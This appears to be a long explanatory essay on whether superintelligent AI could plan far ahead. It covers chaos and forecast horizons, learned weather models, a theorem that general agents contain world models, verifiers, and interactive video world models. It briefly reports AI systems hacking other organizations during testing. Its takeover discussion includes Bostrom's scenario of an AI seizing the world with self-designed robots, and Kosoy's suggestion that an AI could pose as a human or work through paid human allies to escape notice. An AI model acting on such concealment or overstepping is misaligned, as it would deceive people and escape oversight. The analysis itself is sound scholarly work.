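*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) shows how small errors grow, using a simple rule: square the current number and subtract 1.9. Starting from 0.5, this gives −1.65, then about 0.82, and so on without ever repeating. Suppose the number is an object's position in meters and changes once a second. If the first measurement is off by a ten-billionth of a meter, roughly the width of an atom, the prediction is off by more than half after 49 seconds. A measurement a million times as precise extends this to 74 seconds, about four extra seconds for each factor of ten.

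The forecaster in this example knows the rule exactly, so even a perfect simulator doesn't remove the limit. A learned model that gets the rule slightly wrong adds further errors. AlphaZero avoids the limit because it is given the exact board position as well as the exact rules, so its δ₀ is zero.

Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023), conclude that at some tasks no intelligence can far surpass people. One is tic-tac-toe, which people already play almost perfectly. Another is predicting a chaotic system, which is too hard for any intelligence. How far ahead such a system can be predicted grows only logarithmically with precision, so better instruments and bigger computers soon stop helping much.

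Heninger and Johnson allow that intelligence can still be useful in chaotic systems. A forecaster who can't predict the weather on a particular day next year can still predict the average temperature for the season, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, though, even the averages shift unpredictably. Heninger and Johnson also suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behavior impossible to predict, which would make people harder to manipulate.

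Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, objected to Barak and Edelman's argument from chaos. Chaotic systems lose all trace of their starting state if they stay within fixed bounds, as the atmosphere does. But wealth and technology have kept growing over long periods and are still far from any physical limit. A planner can therefore aim to have more money, factories or knowledge in ten years without predicting the events in between.

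Barak answered that the growth is predictable, but a simple method predicts it about as well as a complex one, and the rest is noise that nobody can predict. A cleverer planner would therefore gain little from either the growth or the noise. Kosoy replied that slow and fast processes influence each other, so a planner could start from the slow ones and work back to the steps that would affect them.

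A casino illustrates both positions. A European roulette wheel has 37 numbers, and a winning bet on a single number pays 35 to 1. Nobody at the casino can predict a spin, but over a million separate one-dollar bets, the casino expects to make about $27,000, and about two times in three the result will be within $6,000 of that. As Barak would expect, the forecast takes only arithmetic. But the profit goes to whoever set up the wheel and chose the odds, and a clever planner might be better than others at arranging such situations.

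Readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay made a related point about pinball, which the essay treats as chaotic. A good player can't predict the ball's path many bounces ahead, but doesn't need to, because they keep the ball where the flippers can control it. People deal with the weather similarly when they build houses that are comfortable in any season.

This works because the error in the formula grows only until the next measurement, when it drops back to δ₀. If errors double every day and a half and an agent measures every six hours, the error grows by just 12 percent between measurements. As long as the agent can act strongly enough to correct what has gone wrong, it can keep a system on course for far longer than any single prediction stays accurate.

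Such closed-loop control fails if the agent loses contact with the system or makes an irreversible mistake early on. It also makes foresight less valuable. A thermostat can hold a room at the same temperature for years without a forecast, and a more intelligent one would hardly do better. Closed-loop control is therefore a good reply to the claim that agents can't achieve long-term goals in a chaotic world, but a weaker reply to Barak and Edelman's claim that agents would not be much better than people at achieving them.

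### What learned models have done for hurricane forecasts

Weather is the classic chaotic system, and learned models now predict it better than the physics simulations that forecasters relied on for decades. In August 2026, Google DeepMind published results in *Nature* for its model WeatherNext 2. Its three-day cyclone forecasts were, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Google's *Our WeatherNext 2 AI model demonstrated a massive leap forward* (2026) equates this with roughly a decade of progress in meteorology.

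An earlier paper on the method, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025), compared the new model's predictions of storm tracks with those of GenCast, an older learned model, and found the same one-day advantage. The new model predicts the atmosphere in steps of six hours instead of twelve, which makes storms easier to follow. But a version with twelve-hour steps also beat GenCast on forecasts two or more days ahead, so most of the gain came from better predictions rather than shorter steps.

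The model has also done well on new storms. Through the first week of September 2026, its five-day track forecasts were up to 30 percent more accurate than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, according to Lowry (2026) in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would go to the western Florida Panhandle, according to Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*.

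Its advantage is smaller for a storm's strength, where it has only matched the official forecasts. In the 2025 season, a learned model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storms' tracks excellently but their strength worse than historical averages did. A planner that trusted this model because of its record on tracks would have badly underestimated the danger from wind.

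Even the best models' forecasts can change sharply every six or twelve hours. The hurricane center's forecasters prefer to adjust theirs gradually. Lowry explains that they knowingly give up some accuracy to do so, because an evacuation is expensive to start and hard to reverse. An agent that replans after every prediction would face the same problem. If its model's predictions kept changing, the agent might waste effort switching between plans.

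Learned models have thus extended the horizon by about a day, which can be very valuable to people who have to leave a coast. Even a small lead can be decisive when agents compete. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* concedes this, although its main argument is that superintelligent machines would plan only slightly better than people. It estimates that a chess player who finds a better move than the opponent 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 percent of games. A trader who could see stock prices five seconds further ahead than anyone else could dominate the market, so diminishing returns in foresight don't always mean diminishing returns in money or power.

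Meteorologists still disagree about how far ahead the weather could ever be forecast. The traditional limit of two weeks goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues used two modern models to estimate that measurements good enough to cut the initial error to a tenth would add at most five days to the roughly ten days for which forecasts were then useful. By the formula for the horizon, that gain corresponds to errors doubling every day and a half. Other researchers questioned the methods, and *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) responds to their criticisms.

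Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, another learned model from DeepMind. GraphCast predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead and then starts its next prediction from that one, so a long forecast is a rollout. Vonich and Hakim compared the model's forecasts for 2020 with the actual weather, then worked backward through the neural network to find small changes in the starting conditions that would reduce the error. After many repetitions, the improved starting conditions cut the error at ten days by 86 percent on average, and the longest-tuned forecasts remained better than ordinary ones for more than 30 days.

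But these forecasts used starting conditions that were found by working back from the weather that actually followed. Nobody knows whether forecasters could find equally good ones in advance. When Vonich and Hakim put the same starting conditions into a different learned model, the error fell by at most 21 percent. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from canceling GraphCast's errors rather than from describing the atmosphere more accurately. The experiment is a reason to doubt that nature limits weather forecasts to two weeks, but it doesn't let a planner predict any further ahead.

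### Situations and actions that nobody listed

Weather suits a learned model in one respect, which is that forecasters know which quantities matter, such as temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, and these don't change from day to day. Technology journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks most important problems lack this advantage. In his 2023 Understanding AI essay *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, he argues that chess programs kept improving with more computing power because the rules already contained all the information they needed. In most other work, he argues, people have to find out what they need to know by trying things.

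Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials to find a good filament for the light bulb. Startup founders often build a crude version of a product first because they can't be sure customers want it until they try to sell it. AlphaZero's search tree starts from a complete list of legal moves, but an inventor has no such list. The tree may not include the right material, or the model may have no data on how that material behaves, and searching for longer solves neither problem.

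Lee argues in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* that accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data. The weather models support this. GraphCast learned from records covering 1979 to 2015, or about 54,000 snapshots of the global atmosphere taken at six-hour intervals. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP, in an article published by eNCA, that the AI models learned from a baseline built by physics-based models. No comparable record exists of new product launches, and a product that succeeded in 1985 might fail today, whereas air still obeys the same laws. Weather records also contain almost no deliberate actions. A model trained on them can predict a storm, but a planner needs to predict the effects of the different actions it could take.

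Lee raised this difficulty with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an AI that takes over the world with tiny robots of its own design. Lee asked how the AI could invent them without years of experiments. Bostrom replied that a more intelligent designer could search a huge number of possible designs for one that would work despite the uncertainty. Lego bricks, for example, click into place without careful measurement.

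Engineers do something similar when they make a bridge stronger than they expect it to need to be. Here more search does make up for missing knowledge, because it can find a plan that doesn't depend on the unknown facts. But the designer has to know which facts are uncertain and by roughly how much. A wide safety margin for traffic weight won't protect a bridge from a kind of wind vibration that nobody thought to include in the model. Lee also expects that turning a design into a working machine would still take a lot of human help, and that people would want to know what they were building.

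### Other agents who adapt

A competitor may change course on learning of a rival's plan, unlike a hurricane, which is unaffected by forecasts of its path. Lee quotes the military maxim that no plan survives contact with the enemy. AlphaZero's opponents adapt too, but they can respond only with legal moves, and because chess is zero-sum, AlphaZero can safely prepare for their best reply. Outside games, an opponent can find allies, change the rules or switch the planner off.

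Most dealings between people are also not zero-sum. A planner that assumed everyone would do what hurt it most would never hire an employee or lend money. It would instead have to predict what particular people will do, which is harder than finding the best move against a perfect opponent.

Adaptation also makes steering harder. One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay argued that chaotic systems should be especially easy to control, because someone who knew the state precisely enough could produce a large effect with a tiny push. Another answered that this doesn't work if other agents are watching and can push back. Even much less intelligent agents could cancel the effect if they reacted quickly, and they could also make some of their choices at random.

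Choosing at random can protect a player from a smarter opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each option with a probability of one third wins, loses and draws equally often on average, whatever the opponent does. A superintelligence with a perfect model of this player would do no better than a child. But this protection works only when the options are fixed and choosing at random has little downside. For example, a guard who patrols at random times is hard to avoid, but an intruder can still bribe the guard.

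Barak and Edelman count on people to adapt with the help of AI. For example, AI systems with short-term goals could help prove mathematically that important software is secure, protecting it from both human criminals and AI. Kosoy replied that such a proof covers only what its model of the system describes, so an attacker could exploit a hardware flaw the model leaves out. Barak didn't think the defense depended on such proofs. He argued that attackers and defenders already race to find the same flaws, and that neither side would necessarily gain an advantage if both had AI.

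But defenders can respond only to what they notice. Kosoy suggested that an AI might pose as a human or work through people who gained money and status by helping it. Its rivals might then see only an unusually successful company and respond as they would to any competitor.

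## The case that agents do not need a separate simulator

The first two views differ on how much an agent would gain from a good simulator. A third view is that this question matters less than it seems, because the most useful agents of 2026 already do long and varied work without a separate simulator. These agents use language models, neural networks trained to predict text, and combine what the models learned from that text with feedback from the real world.

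In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model. On this view, a machine could behave intelligently by sensing and acting, without a built-in model of its surroundings.

### How a language-model agent works

Suppose someone asks an agent to fix the login page of a website. The language model receives the request and a list of tools, such as one for opening files and one for running commands. It writes out its reasoning and calls the tool to open the file that handles logins. Ordinary software opens the file and adds its contents to the model's input for the next step. The model might then change a line, run the website's tests and, if they fail, use the error message to try a different change.

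This is closed-loop control, and no part of the agent has the specific job of predicting what an action will do. But the agent may still look ahead. If it reasons that renaming a field would break the mobile app, it has predicted the result of an action it hasn't taken. The language model then does some of a simulator's work, in words. (Researchers also use language models as explicit simulators of websites and people, which is a different approach.)

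Software also gives the agent something close to AlphaZero's simulator. The agent can copy a program, change the copy, run it, and delete it if the change doesn't work. It can't test an email on a copy of a customer in the same way, so success at programming is weaker evidence for the third view than it first appears.

### How long and how varied the tasks are

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines METR's main measure, the 50 percent time horizon, as how long people take to complete the software tasks that an AI solves half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such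 as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The one-week figure is rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time barely depended on the method. But a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour week could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. Fithian also found that the difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

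The tasks are also varied. AlphaZero needed a separately trained network for each game, while OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra filling in online forms, updating customer records, organizing a calendar, doing research online, analyzing scientific data, building a website, and installing and testing software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task.

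Language-model agents can thus do long and varied work without a separate simulator, but this doesn't show that they pursue goals as AlphaZero does. An agent might complete a week of programming by taking a sensible next step each time, without comparing the consequences of different plans. Researchers could test whether an agent compares plans by altering its predictions or giving it more time to think.

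Agents that learn from real feedback also make their mistakes in the real world. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) cites disclosures that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked other organizations during testing. Yang proposed letting agents practice in a world model to avoid this kind of accident.

### A proof that general agents contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have an accurate world model in its policy, even if nobody built one into it. This limits Brooks's idea, which suggests that an agent can become capable without learning a world model.

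The proof concerns an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability p. A world model here is a list of estimates of all these probabilities.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state at the next step or eventually. Harder goals put several simple goals in sequence, and the number of them is the goal's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to compare the chance that the repair fails with the chance that it can't find an engineer.

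The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Richens and colleagues require only that, for every goal up to depth n,

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) · best possible chance of success

This is a regret bound, meaning a limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.5, the agent has to succeed at least half as often as the best agent. The bound applies to every goal in the set, so an agent can't make up for complete failure at one goal by excelling at another.

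The proof then gives the agent a series of choices between two alternatives and infers p from what it chooses. The first alternative is to start with action a, then get from s to s′ at most k times in N attempts. The second is to start with a different action, b, then do so more than k times in N attempts. The opening action only shows which alternative the agent has chosen and doesn't count as an attempt. When k is small, the second alternative is more likely to succeed. As k grows, a good agent eventually switches to the first, and the k at which it switches shows roughly how often it gets from s to s′ in N attempts.

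### An example with two states

Suppose an agent can either press a lamp's unreliable switch or wait. Pressing the switch turns the lamp on 70 percent of the time if it is off, and always turns it off if it is on. Waiting changes nothing. An observer who doesn't know the 70 percent figure can work it out from the agent's choices.

The observer offers the agent these alternatives with N = 10: press first, then have the lamp come on at most k times in ten attempts, or wait first, then have it come on more than k times. After each success, the agent turns the lamp off before trying again. The number of successes follows the binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

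| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | wait |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | wait |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | press |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | press |

A perfect agent switches from waiting to pressing at k = 7. Richens and colleagues subtract one half from 7 and divide by N, which gives an estimate of 6.5/10 = 0.65. The observer gets this estimate without looking inside the agent or touching the lamp.

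An imperfect agent gives a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.5, the agent may choose the worse alternative if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. At k = 6, the worse alternative succeeds 35 percent of the time and the better one 65 percent, so the agent may already press. At k = 7, it may still wait. The switch can therefore come at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate can range from 0.55 to 0.75.

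More attempts narrow the range. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal. In the first, the agent gets the lamp off and presses, and in the second, it sees the required result. The opening action adds one more step, so a goal with N attempts has depth 2N + 1.

| Attempts | Goal depth | Estimate from a perfect agent | Possible estimates with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.75 |
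| 100 | 201 | 0.695 | 0.675 to 0.715 |

### How the error depends on goal depth

For any agent that satisfies the regret bound, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The formula follows from how widely the number of successes varies. The average number in N attempts is Np, and a standard inequality shows that the switch is at most √(Np(1 − p)/(1 − δ)) away from it. Dividing by N bounds the error in p, and replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the formula. For the lamp with δ = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.20 at depth 21 and 0.06 at depth 201. To halve this bound, the agent has to handle goals about four times as deep.

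An agent that often fails can still contain an accurate model. If it succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent would, δ is 0.9, and the same guarantee requires about five times the depth needed at δ = 0.5. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If pressing the switch started a fire once in a thousand times, the error at depth 201 with δ = 0.5 could be more than four times the true probability. An agent could therefore satisfy the bound and contain almost no information about the fires, which a planner would most need to predict.

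The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that looks only one step ahead. If such an agent wants the lamp on at the next step, it only has to know that pressing works better than waiting, which would still be true if pressing worked 7 percent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect one-step agent may give no information about the probabilities. If all actions have the same effects, for example, every choice is equally good, whatever those effects are. For goals with several steps, the agent has to know how often an action works, not just which action works best.

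Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents broke the regret bound, failing completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the probabilities well. For agents that had learned from 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, then stopped falling. However, these agents already planned with an explicit learned model. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that an agent without an explicit model would acquire one.

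### Who gains from the theorem

The theorem supports the third view in one way, because if a general agent already contains a world model, its designers don't have to add one. They can train it on many different tasks, and the model will form along the way. Richens and colleagues suggest this could explain why language models can do some tasks nobody trained them for.

But the theorem also supports the view that world models are the main barrier. *General agents need world models*, a short summary of the paper, concludes that there is no "model-free path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and that researchers should concentrate on learning good world models. An agent's knowledge of how the world works limits how general it can be. If the world is too open for anyone to learn an accurate model of it, as the second view holds, no agent can reliably achieve a wide range of long-term goals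 in it.

The theorem proves that the policy contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An observer could extract the model and give it to a planner, but even the test environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, and estimating each one takes several questions. The real world has far more states, and Richens and colleagues leave finding methods that could handle them to future work.

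The assumptions are also far from everyday conditions:

- The agent sees the complete state of the environment. A real agent can't see what a customer is thinking or what is on somebody else's computer. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about such hidden facts.
- The agent can get from any state to any other. This rules out irreversible events, such as an accident that destroys the agent. Even chess fails this condition within a single game, since captured pieces don't return.
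- The probabilities never change. People, in contrast, adapt once they notice what an agent is doing.

The theorem therefore proves that GPT-6 Astra contains an accurate model of the world only if GPT-6 Astra satisfies something like the regret bound. Its record on open-ended work gives reason to doubt that it does.

### Simulators and verifiers

Another explanation for what language-model agents have achieved is that they do best where a program can check their results. Such a program, called a verifier, tests whether a finished result is correct, while a simulator predicts what an action would lead to. A combination lock works like a verifier, because it opens only for the right number but gives no hint about which number to try next. A flight simulator predicts how a plane will respond to the controls, but it doesn't check whether the pilot chose the right destination.

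A verifier makes an unreliable agent usable. Suppose an agent has only a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99 percent, and the verifier picks out the correct answer. Without a verifier, somebody would have to find about ten correct answers among almost 10,000 wrong ones.

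Verifiers also help with training because they supply a reliable reward. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check solutions automatically. It is harder to use for tasks where success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a new direction for scientific research.

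The mathematics of autumn 2026 is the best example. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, dates the proof to October 18. By the next day, the proof had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents had spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and found a solution that also passed a computer check. Live Science reported a dispute over credit for the method, which does not affect the proof's correctness.

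These agents had no model of physical or social events. They didn't need one because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on how anyone responds to it, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. Mathematics is good evidence that agents can reach superhuman results without simulating the outside world, but weak evidence about goals that depend on how the world responds.

Mathematics and programming, the two fields in which AI has improved most, offer both a simulator and a verifier, so we can't tell from their progress which was more important. Lean can check a proof one step at a time and show what remains to be proved after each step. Used this way, it is an exact simulator of the proof's state as well as a verifier. Similarly, running a program both shows what it does and checks whether it works.

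Checkable tasks also do not all improve together. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* separate scores for the two fields on an index run by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A verifier helps, but differences in data and training evidently matter too.

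### Weaker results on open-ended work

If verifiers explain much of the recent progress, agents should do worse where nobody can check the result automatically. Several tests from late 2026 found that they do. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

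Epoch AI tested whether AI models could do its employees' work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

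*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six newer models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have solved the problem.

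GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Easily graded tests were thus a poor guide to which model would do better at the real work. But Fable 5.2 also scored well above Fable 5.1, which got 65 percent a month earlier. Models may be improving quickly at open-ended work too, although none yet meets the standard.

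In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This is good evidence of a gap, but a first round of tests can't show that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models.

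*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) also suggests that the gap is large. It compares estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of the tasks their models complete. At a success rate of 80 percent, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real work at an AI laboratory is messier than a benchmark, so a model that handles a week-long test task may need help with a much shorter real job.

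### What the gap says about simulators

An agent drafting a research article, one of Epoch's tasks, can produce as many versions as it likes, but it lacks a reliable way to tell which one is best. A simulator that predicted the world perfectly wouldn't supply that unless it also predicted what good editors would think. The view that a missing simulator is the main barrier, because agents have nowhere to practice open-ended work, fits drug trials better, since those take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask what prevents testing drugs by computer simulation instead, although they expect institutions to limit the speed of change more than AI's capabilities do.

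People who think the world is too open for lookahead would expect weak results on open-ended work. But most of the tests involved work that experts could judge as soon as it was finished, which makes it short-term by Barak and Edelman's definition. The failures therefore don't confirm their claim about planning over years.

Supporters of the third view can attribute the gap to training. With better feedback on judgment and taste, agents might improve at open-ended work as they did at programming, still without a separate simulator. The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is consistent with this, but one comparison can't show what caused the jump.

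Tasks that offer only a verifier or only a simulator would better distinguish between these explanations. For example, an agent might run an online shop for three months to make as much profit as possible. The accounts would show exactly how much it made, but nobody could compute in advance how customers would respond to a new price. An agent designing video game levels could simulate them perfectly, but no program could check whether people would enjoy them. If agents came to outperform the best people at running the shop but not at designing the levels, the lack of a verifier would seem to be the greater obstacle. The opposite result would suggest that agents mainly lack a simulator.

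## What video and interactive world models can simulate

An interactive video model is the closest thing to a general-purpose simulator of the real world, if agents do need one. It is a neural network that generates video frame by frame while a person or an AI agent acts in the scene. MuZero's learned model covers a single game, while one interactive video model can show a ski slope, a laboratory or a crowded train station. It is much harder to establish whether the video shows what would really happen there.

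### How the model produces each frame

Genie 2, a Google DeepMind model from December 2024, starts from a single picture, which an encoder compresses into a grid of numbers called a latent frame (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, *Genie 2*, 2024). A transformer, the type of network behind language models, predicts the next latent frame from the latent frames so far and the user's latest action, such as pressing W to walk forward. A decoder turns the prediction into a picture, and the new latent frame becomes part of the input for the next step.

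The video is therefore a rollout. It is one of many possible rollouts because the network makes each frame by gradually removing noise from a random starting pattern, and a different pattern can lead to a different frame.

Genie 2 learned from a large collection of videos which parts of a scene an action should affect. For example, pressing an arrow key should move a robot but not the trees around it. Genie 2 can also generate different futures from the same picture when a user presses different keys. A planner needs this ability to compare actions. In one of the developers' examples, a knight facing three stone archways can go through any of them.

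The developers also published some failures. In one video, a ghost appears in a garden although the player has done nothing. In another, a character does parkour instead of snowboarding.

### Predicting features instead of pictures

A model that draws pictures has to draw every leaf on every tree, even though nobody could predict how each leaf will move and few plans depend on it. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, avoids this by predicting abstract features, which are lists of numbers that summarize what different parts of a video contain.

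V-JEPA 2 learns in two stages. In the first, an encoder computes features from a partly hidden video, and a predictor network estimates the features of the hidden parts. Training reduces the difference between these estimates and the features that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computes from the complete video. Without the slow copy, the networks could reach zero error by giving every video the same features.

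The first stage teaches the model how scenes tend to continue, but not how a robot's actions affect them. In the second stage, Meta's researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It uses the current features and a movement of the robot's arm to predict the next features. A planner can compare these predicted features with those of a photograph of the goal, such as a cup on a shelf.

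Genie 2's latent frames are also compressed, but they have to keep enough detail for the decoder to draw a picture. V-JEPA 2's features don't, so the encoder can discard whatever is unpredictable. MuZero's hidden states don't need that detail either, but its training keeps what helps to predict rewards and good moves. V-JEPA 2's first stage of training involves no reward, so it might discard a small detail that a task depends on. People also can't watch a rollout of features to see where it went wrong.

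### From Sora to Genie 4

OpenAI introduced the video generator Sora in February 2024 with a technical report titled "Video Generation Models as World Simulators." According to *A Survey* (2025), the report promoted video generators as engines for simulating the physical world. But Sora produced a whole clip from a written prompt, and the user couldn't act partway through. Genie 2 accepted an action at every frame. It could keep a world consistent for up to a minute, though most examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. Only a version with lower picture quality ran in real time.

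In January 2025 the chipmaker NVIDIA released Cosmos, a family of video models for developers of robots and self-driving cars. That August, *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) presented Google DeepMind's next model. Genie 3 generated 24 frames per second in real time and kept its worlds largely consistent for several minutes. If a user returned to a place within about a minute, it usually looked the same. In January 2026, *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) announced that Google's highest-paying US subscribers could try the model.

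Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, announced the current version on October 27, 2026, with sound, more natural human movement and better physics. Users move around with a keyboard and mouse, and can type instructions to change the weather or add a character. Other Gemini models help keep events coherent. One splits a complicated request into steps and monitors the scene to keep those steps on track, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*.

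The model's web page, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, lists several limitations that matter for planning:

- Genie 4 supports around a minute of continuous interaction.
- Details can drift, and objects can change or vanish. This gets worse as a session goes on, after several complicated requests, or when the user moves around.
- Complex interactions between users and several independent agents remain an unsolved research problem.
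- The model can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy.

Genie 3's developers had stated a limit of "a few minutes," so session length has not risen steadily from one version to the next. Gangwar reports two minutes for Genie 4 and one minute for Genie 3, but neither figure matches the developers' own. A minute is long enough to pick up a cup or cross a room, but far too short for the business strategies Barak and Edelman had in mind, unless something else connects many short predictions into a long plan.

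### A robot plan rendered as video

In a robotics demonstration, Google DeepMind tried combining Genie 4 with Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose AI model. Argon writes a detailed plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates a video of a robot carrying them out.

This planning involves a world model, but it isn't lookahead, because Gemini writes only one plan and Genie 4 illustrates it. Genie 4 could play the same role for Gemini as the rules of chess play in AlphaZero's search only if its video could show a plan failing and Gemini then used the failure to choose a different plan.

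*Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a version with feedback. Argon steers a pair of robot hands inside Gemini Omni, the video model that Genie 4 builds on, to arrange five Scrabble tiles into the word ARGON. Over 33 steps, it requests a movement, inspects frames from the resulting video and then writes the next request. This is closed-loop control inside a learned model, although Argon still corrects one sequence of events instead of comparing several.

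Argon's instructions are to request one simple movement at a time and to state which areas become empty after an object moves, so the language model helps keep track of the scene. The video ends with the right word, but this doesn't prove that real robot hands following the same steps would spell it.

Argon used a conventional simulator to prepare for a task on a real robot. Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, had to step on the pedal of a trash bin and drop a soda can into the bin. Argon built a copy of the bin in MuJoCo, a program that computes movement from the laws of physics, and practiced balancing on three legs there.

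Another problem is that if a caption says the cup ends up on the shelf, the video model may put it there even if the robot's movement would not. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises the same doubt about a falling apple, which may fall because the model has learned how objects move or because the prompt mentioned the fall. Experiments can distinguish between these explanations.

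### Physical laws or familiar patterns

In an early experiment of this kind, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video models only on videos from a two-dimensional simulator, in which simple shapes moved and collided exactly as Newton's laws require. They could then measure how far the shapes in a generated video departed from the correct motion.

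The video models that Kang and colleagues trained were almost perfect on new videos in which objects had familiar sizes and speeds. The models also learned to handle new combinations of familiar objects if the training was varied enough. Raising the number of combinations in training from 6 to 60 cut the share of videos that people judged physically wrong from 67 to 10 percent. But the models failed on sizes and speeds outside the training range, and neither more data nor a larger network fixed this.

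The models seemed to imitate the most similar training video instead of applying a law. Similarity depended mainly on color, then on size, speed and shape. For example, a model trained on red balls and blue squares turned a blue ball into a blue square.

Those were small models trained on artificial videos. *Motion Without State* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine large models that companies had already trained, including NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Alibaba's Wan 3.0. Each model received a picture of a ball on a track, or above a set of angled paddles, and generated what happened next. Li and colleagues changed the shape of the track, the wording of the prompt or the length of the clip while keeping everything else the same. They tracked the ball in more than 5,000 videos and compared its path with the path computed by a physics simulator.

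The clearest test used a ball rolling toward a barrier. If friction is negligible, the ball's speed v at height h satisfies

v² = v₀² + 2g(h₀ − h)

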